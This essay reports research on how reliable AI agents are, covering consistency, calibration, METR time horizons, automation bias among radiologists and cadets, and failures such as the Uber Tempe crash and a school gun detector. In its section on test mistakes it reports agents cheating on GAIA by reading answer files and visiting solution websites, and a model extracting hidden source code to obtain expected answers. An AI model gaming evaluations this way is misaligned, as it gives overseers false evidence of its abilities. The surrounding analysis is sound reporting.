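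With only five runs per task, the formula somewhat overstates consistency. An agent that succeeded or failed at random, with even odds, would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. The researchers also turned off the random choice of tokens wherever a model allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these.

In the corrected results from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The table compares the least and most accurate agents.

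| | Least accurate | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability (Brier) | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy has risen much faster than reliability. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the conclusion still holds when each is measured by its distance from a perfect score. Between these two agents, the failure rate falls by 76%, while the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by 52%. Higher accuracy doesn't always bring higher reliability. One agent with 27.6% accuracy scored 0.76 for reliability, and another with 52.8% accuracy scored 0.73.

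The overall score probably overstates the newer agents' reliability. About four fifths of the difference in reliability between the two agents in the table comes from predictability, and the Brier score tends to rise with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at predicting its own failures. An agent that always reported 80% confidence would score 0.46 with 16.7% accuracy and 0.84 with 80% accuracy, almost the same rise as the one between the two agents. Consistency and robustness each rose by only 0.05, though robustness had little room to improve.

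The most accurate agent scored 0.85 for consistency of outcome, so roughly a fifth of its tasks succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task.

### Better calibration, mixed discrimination

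Newer models, particularly Anthropic's, are clearly better calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues credit later stages of training with reducing overconfidence. Some of the gain may instead come from accuracy rising to match confidence that was always high, since an agent that always reports 80% confidence becomes perfectly calibrated once it is right 80% of the time. On τ-bench, the agents remained severely overconfident, and only newer Claude models improved, though modestly. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

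The results for discrimination depend on the benchmark. On GAIA, most models could raise their accuracy somewhat by abstaining when their confidence was low, but newer models were no better at this, and some of the newest were worse. On τ-bench, discrimination improved in newer models, but from a very low level. For most of them, abstaining worked no better than skipping tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to pick out their failures.

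Across both benchmarks, discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent was at the bottom of that range. Its confidence scores would be almost useless for deciding which answers to check. The τ-bench numbers are imprecise because an agent that fails 20% of 26 tasks fails only about five, so its score depends heavily on how it rated those few. But GAIA is much larger and shows no improvement.

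### Rewording, faults and rules

An agent's success can depend on how users phrase their instructions. GPT-4o rewrote the instructions in the style of hurried users, with abbreviations, missing words and typos. One question about the population of France's capital became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". Agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. An agent that normally gets 80% right would get 72% right if it kept 90% of its accuracy.

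Most leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, but several handled it much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does limited damage on τ-bench because the agent has only a few valid actions, while on GAIA a slightly different reading can start the agent on a different search and the differences can compound. Some of the loss could come from the rewording itself, if GPT-4o's versions left out information or made a question ambiguous.

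Agents handled technical faults much better. The researchers made 20% of tool calls fail with timeouts, server errors and similar problems, and most agents did almost as well as they did without these faults. But the test was fairly gentle. By the paper's description, a failed call gets up to three retries, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about one fault in ten, or 2% of all calls, would be permanent. Changes in data format also did little harm.

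Agents improved more at following rules. The least accurate agent broke a rule in a third of its tasks, while the most accurate did so in about 1%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. A language model judged whether an agent had broken a rule, so the exact rates are uncertain, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think poor reliability will hold agents back, but in *New Paper* they consider how they could be wrong. Very accurate agents might not need to give warning, since users may tolerate a 1% error rate even if the errors are unpredictable. They reply that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that language models are on course for that. A straight line through their earlier results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject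 that forecast because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That seems plausible, but their data come from much lower levels and can't confirm it.

### Mistakes in the tests

The study's first version miscalculated its consistency scores. The formula gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all end the same way, so a task solved four times out of five scored the same as one solved three times out of five. Four outside readers spotted the mistake. The preprint reported scores of 30% to 75%, and the corrected scores run from 55% to 87%.

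The study used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Wrong keys make agents look overconfident because correct, confident answers are marked wrong. Removing the faulty tasks improved calibration but did not reliably improve consistency, so the errors do not explain all of the weakness.

Some agents could cheat on GAIA. The folder holding each task's files also contained the answer, a file path revealed the benchmark's name, and many agents went straight to websites that published the solutions. Other faults held agents back, such as a missing software component that made them fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. The researchers fixed these problems before producing the corrected results.

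METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found more cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The test result depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts (METR, 2026). A score can therefore fail to give warning because the agent has found a way to get it without doing the task.

### Half the time, or four times in five

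METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that agents can complete. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks against the clock, agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five. If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer,

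$$\text{80\% horizon} = h \left( \tfrac{1}{4} \right)^{1/\beta}.$$

METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its analysis implies an 80% horizon of little more than an hour. Claude Mythos Preview, released later, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, the longest METR's tasks could reliably measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives that model's 80% horizon as about 4 hours. In this newest pair of figures for one model, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% cuts the length of the tasks one can hand over to about a quarter.

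Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance at all. He is largely right about the headline figure, but the 80% horizon has also grown quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of just 27 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR gives no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

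The size of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened its curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's margin of error for the 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

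A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart would know when to rely on it, but a task's length isn't enough to tell which group it belongs to.

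METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a program must be able to score them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included tasks requiring judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

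On real research tasks inside AI companies, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. METR's figure is 4 hours, partly because METR times people who are new to a task. Someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, which could account for most of the gap with OpenAI's figure but less of the gap with Google's.

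An agent's past success rate on each type of task may be a simpler warning than a confidence score. In OpenAI's own results, reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March. That trend is uncertain because staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring model training but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models. A manager who knew those two rates would know to check the code first, whatever confidence the agent reported.

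## Why do people rely on systems that can fail this way?

Knowing where a system tends to fail helps only if people check its work there, and they often don't. When a system is usually right, its users have good reason to accept its answers, and out of habit they also accept the wrong ones.

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the terms misuse and disuse for relying too much and too little on automation. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See argue that people's trust should match what the system can do. Trust then needs calibration and discrimination, much as a confidence score does. Lee and See also separate trust from reliance, because reliance also depends on workload and self-confidence; a tired doctor, for example, may follow a system she doesn't much trust.

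Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm. With complacency, people stop monitoring the system closely enough to notice a fault. Loss of skill develops more slowly, and someone who has lost the skill may miss a fault even when looking closely.

### How a better system can let more errors through

Suppose a system gets 2% of cases wrong and its operator catches 80% of the errors. Engineers then halve the error rate to 1%. The operator meets errors less often, pays less attention and now catches only 40% of them. The share of cases with an uncaught error goes from

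$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.80) = 0.4\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.01 \times (1 - 0.40) = 0.6\%.$$

In 10,000 cases, the system makes 100 errors instead of 200, but the operator misses 60 instead of 40. The improvement would have reduced the number of missed errors if the operator had still caught more than 60% of errors.

These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that operators respond in this direction. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This finding doesn't show whether the extra errors usually outweigh the gain in accuracy.

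Even a diligent operator may come to rely on the system, because each error takes longer to find as errors become rarer. If a careful check takes a minute and 1% of outputs are wrong, she spends an average of 100 minutes checking for every error she could find. At an error rate of 0.1%, she spends nearly 17 hours.

### Why it is hard to know when to check a network

Personal experience is a poor guide to rare errors. If a network is wrong 1% of the time, more than a third of new users will see no errors in their first 100 cases. Even a much longer record is weak evidence of how well the network will work after a hospital buys a new scanner.

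People also tend to expect a machine to make the same kinds of mistakes as a human colleague. A radiologist who can spot a slightly collapsed lung will almost certainly spot a badly collapsed one. But a network that has learned to detect chest tubes may flag a slight collapse in a patient already treated with a tube and miss a severe one in a patient who has no tube yet. A doctor who double-checks only the X-rays she finds difficult would then miss the network's errors on the easy ones.

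Language models also use persuasive wording. Lee and See describe research in which people responded to computers somewhat as they do to other people. Dominant users tended to prefer software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tended to prefer more tentative software. Wording can therefore affect how people receive advice, whatever its quality. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

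Researchers have begun to run experiments with language models. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which trainee doctors assessed breast images with the help of a risk estimate and a stated interpretation that was sometimes wrong. The researchers counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the wrong interpretation. This includes mistakes the trainees would have made alone, so the count is hard to interpret without a comparison with unaided answers.

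### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Hospitals often hope that a doctor and an AI tool will catch each other's errors. Five radiology societies warned in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024) that recent studies cast doubt on this.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

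| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Both columns show readings made with a suggestion, so the drop combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The radiologists might have scored below 80% without suggestions. After the first ten, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, an error rate no hospital would knowingly accept. This gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious than they would get in practice. However, they may have taken less care because a mistake in an experiment harms no patient.

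*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Nine readers are too few to show that experience fully protects against this bias, and it clearly did not fully protect the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study.

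A warning may not stop people from relying on an AI system. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. It also describes a pathology assistant that improved results overall but led its users to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would have missed this bias.

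### Friendly and enemy aircraft

Outside medicine, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds. In each timed round, they gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random, and described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

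People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts the first answer about half the time, so they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. That is hard to call excessive, because during practice they had averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate of switching answers was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern fits that explanation, but switching isn't always a mistake, since half of the advice was right. The 16% estimate is also based on few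 people, because three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on the background scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To isolate automation bias, they looked at wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to recognise that the advice was wrong. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

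The cadets' trust was therefore closer to what Lee and See recommend. Training may be the reason, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys were three years apart. Cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. The adjustment accounts for that gap as far as five practice rounds can measure it, but it can't account for how seriously each group took a military exercise.

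### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of skill. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and for a trial they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

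The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the system arrived, they still did almost half of their examinations without it (648 of 1,382), so if the AI caused the drop, regular unaided practice did not prevent it.

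It is uncertain whether the AI caused this. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which could strongly affect what they found. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so any extra misses may have been mostly less dangerous growths. Zhou also cites an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze moved around less when the AI was marking growths. Doctors who get used to waiting for a marker may search less widely when there isn't one.

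*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

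| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. The trial also does not rule out a modest loss, since the experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth after the AI was removed were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

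AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with it later performed better, though the study included only six doctors. There is less evidence about language models. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain engagement than people who wrote without AI. The experiment measured effort during the task, and someone can put less effort into an essay without becoming a worse writer.

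### Explanations make people agree more

If a system gave its reasons, a user might spot the bad ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three sets of tasks with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Working with the AI improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

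Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person and AI together. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often tends to raise their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content. The test by Bansal and colleagues is harder and more informative because it pairs people with an equally accurate AI, so they gain most by telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

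Even an accurate explanation may not help a user check a system's answer. A map that highlights part of a lung gives the doctor a reason to agree with the system, but she still has to judge whether that part looks diseased, which was the original task. An explanation is more useful when it makes checking the answer much quicker than redoing the work. If an assistant reports a contract deadline and shows the sentence it came from, the user can confirm it in seconds. A fluent paragraph about how the assistant found the deadline is harder to check and may be more convincing.

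Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as evidence that both simplistic explanations and mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best got users to verify the output independently.

### Rejecting a system that works

People also reject systems that would outperform them. Lee and See mention paper mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues named this algorithm aversion and found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Seeing one error can apparently reduce people's trust in an algorithm more than their trust in a person.

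Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably overstates aversion. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 1,560 of those rounds would have had it. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, where keeping that answer doesn't mean rejecting advice.

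Unjustified rejection can make human oversight worse than no oversight. In the operator example, the improved system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and the operator corrects 40 of them. If she also wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,900 correct outputs, she adds 99 errors. To reduce the total number of errors, she must wrongly override fewer than about one in 250 correct outputs. A higher rate can still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are worse than the ones she adds, for example, if she catches missed cancers but orders some unnecessary scans.

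Colonoscopy is one example of what doctors might lose by refusing AI. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of that gap may come from doctors doing worse without AI once they are used to it. There is also little evidence on whether the extra detections prevent cancer, and in 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against the systems.

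Rejecting a system with good published results can be sensible. Zhou's clinic tried one for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without, and stopped using it. A trial on the clinic's own patients is better evidence than a single memorable mistake.

### Training, answering first and planted errors

The West Point results suggest that training may help, but they can't establish that it does. General warnings did little for the clinicians reading chest X-rays, perhaps because knowing that a system is unreliable doesn't help anyone identify which answers to doubt. Training clinicians on actual wrong outputs and the conditions that produced them would at least give them something to look for. They would need new examples whenever the developer updated the network.

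An organisation can also require people to record their own answer before they see the system's. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, and members of the public still switched to the AI's answer in about 18% of the easier rounds where that answer was wrong, so it doesn't eliminate automation bias. But it keeps people doing the task and leaves a record of disagreements to investigate. Recording answers first takes as much human time as working without the system, though a hospital could reduce that time by requiring it for only a random tenth of X-rays. It is less practical for agents, because a user who has to do several hours of work before seeing the agent's version has little reason to use the agent.

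Planting errors makes them less rare for the people who check a system's outputs. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into some X-rays of luggage to keep screeners alert. A hospital could similarly show its doctors a few deliberately wrong outputs and correct them before anyone acted on them. If the system is wrong 1% of the time and the hospital plants errors in another 2% of cases, doctors see about three times as many errors. Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate automation gives some reason to expect this to help, though it is not a direct test.

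The planted errors would also let the hospital measure the catch rate, which is otherwise hard because the errors people miss may never come to light. If doctors caught 40 of 100 planted errors, the hospital could estimate their catch rate at 40%, give or take about ten points. That estimate applies to real errors only if they resemble the planted ones. Engineers can plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of, and a network that relies on an undiscovered shortcut will make other kinds.

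## What has happened where such systems were deployed?

The failures of hospital tools such as Epic's sepsis model were hard to notice, and only later studies counted the patients they missed. Failures on roads, in schools and in policing have been easier to see, and investigators have reconstructed some of them almost second by second. In several cases the software's mistake caused harm only because of other things engineers or users had done.

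### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

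| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
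| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its type. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. It did this repeatedly as Herzberg walked across the road. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

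Engineers had chosen to make Uber's software discard an object's past positions when its label changed, and they had overlooked jaywalkers. The changing labels look like brittleness, since a person wheeling a bicycle doesn't fit neatly into one category. But if the software had kept the past positions, it could have detected that something was crossing the road, even with the same unsteady labels. After the crash, Uber changed it to keep an object's history when its label changes.

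Uber had also limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, a rate it took 1.4 seconds to reach. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, so braking had to start at least 2.1 seconds before impact. The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. When it first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, at 2.6 seconds, the car could still just have stopped in time if the software had detected that she was moving sideways.

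Hard braking would still have helped 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was about 22 metres away, and the local police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to respond, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly than the 39 mph at which it did. Instead, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It then sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

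Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. She looked up from her phone about a second before impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and she began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, and had recently reduced the number of operators in each car to one. The software reported no fault during the trip, so nothing warned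 the operator that it was misreading the scene.

According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, about twice the time the car needed to stop. However, the engineers knew every detail of this crash when they revised the software, so replaying it is an easy test.

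### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

The Uber car detected Herzberg in good time. A current US inquiry concerns cars whose cameras may not get a clear view of the road and which may not alert the driver when this happens.

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Tesla system that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention and intervene when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added software to detect when something such as glare or dust obscured the cameras' view, and to warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into this software in October 2024. Its summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

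In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras' view, such as fog or dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. A driver warned that late has very little time to slow down and take over.

Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

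Nine crashes can't show whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in fog. Tesla told the regulator that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher. The rate also depends on how far the cars drove in poor visibility with FSD on. In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, the regulator asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not by visibility. It also asks how long the software takes to notice an obscured view and alert the driver, and for the background to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

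NHTSA moved the inquiry to its next stage, an engineering analysis, on 18 March 2026. It now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, and the regulator has not yet concluded that they have a defect. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that the inquiry was still open after a crash on 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla drove through a closed section of a California freeway and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash is not yet evidence about the system. If his account is true, he clearly misused it.

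### The weapon detector and the snack packet

In October 2025, police officers with guns drawn detained four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them, Taki Allen, had been holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, a system that searches images from the school district's cameras for guns, had reported him as a possible threat.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. Omnilert sent its alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 trained staff had looked at the image and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived at 7:23.

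Human review therefore caught the network's error within about two minutes, but that didn't protect the students. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found, according to The Baltimore Banner, that the principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the picture, which can make the text message cancelling an alert easy to miss. She noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police. The students sued in November 2026. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, their lawsuit claims instead that the principal overrode the cancellation, and that the officers had the picture but didn't look at it properly before they drew their guns.

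Nobody has established why the network made the mistake. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, while a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Engineers could test both explanations by changing the hand or the lighting in the picture and running the network again.

### Why most alarms are false

The Baltimore Banner also reports that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Even a very accurate detector can produce figures like these when guns are rare.

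Suppose that one image in a million shows a real weapon. A detector flags 99% of the images with a weapon and only 0.01% of the others. The share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 10^{-6}}{0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.0001 \times (1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 1\%.$$

In ten million images, the detector finds about 10 real weapons and raises 1,000 false alarms. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change the result. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one image in a million, a hundredfold improvement.

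These numbers are invented, and the district's alerts are an imperfect measure of the real rate. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* says the lawsuit treats the other 99% as false positives. Some of them may have been correct detections that needed no police response, such as a gun carried by an officer. But the students' lawyer says there are 12 false alarms a day, which is only about one every two years for each of the district's 9,500 cameras. A school that tested the system on a single camera for a month would probably see no false alarms.

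Human review makes alerts much more reliable. If reviewers approve 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, they pass on about 9 real and 10 false alarms from the 1,010 above, so nearly half of the alerts that reach the police are real. This benefit is lost when someone acts on an alert that reviewers have cancelled.

The complaint also alleges that the alert about Allen had a 90% confidence rating, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026). If such ratings are common, they are probably far too high, given how few alerts needed the police, and a principal who read "90%" would have no way of knowing that.

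Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more guns. Omnilert says it sends people anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. But greater sensitivity doesn't help when the camera can't see the gun. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the same system failed to detect a hidden gun before the fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025.

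### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Police use face recognition to compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with a large collection of others. Almost everyone in the collection is innocent of the crime, so even a low error rate can produce several false matches. If the software wrongly matches one face in a million and the collection contains 10 million photographs, a search returns about ten innocent people. If the culprit is not in the collection, every match is wrong.

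In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched his driving licence photograph to a poor-quality image from the shop's security camera. Detectives had then shown six photographs, including his, to a security contractor who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft, and she picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

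The contractor's choice was not independent confirmation, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and anyone comparing photographs with that video was likely to pick him too. Detroit police repeated the mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face-recognition match and a photo lineup. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. The city's police chief blamed poor detective work, not the software.

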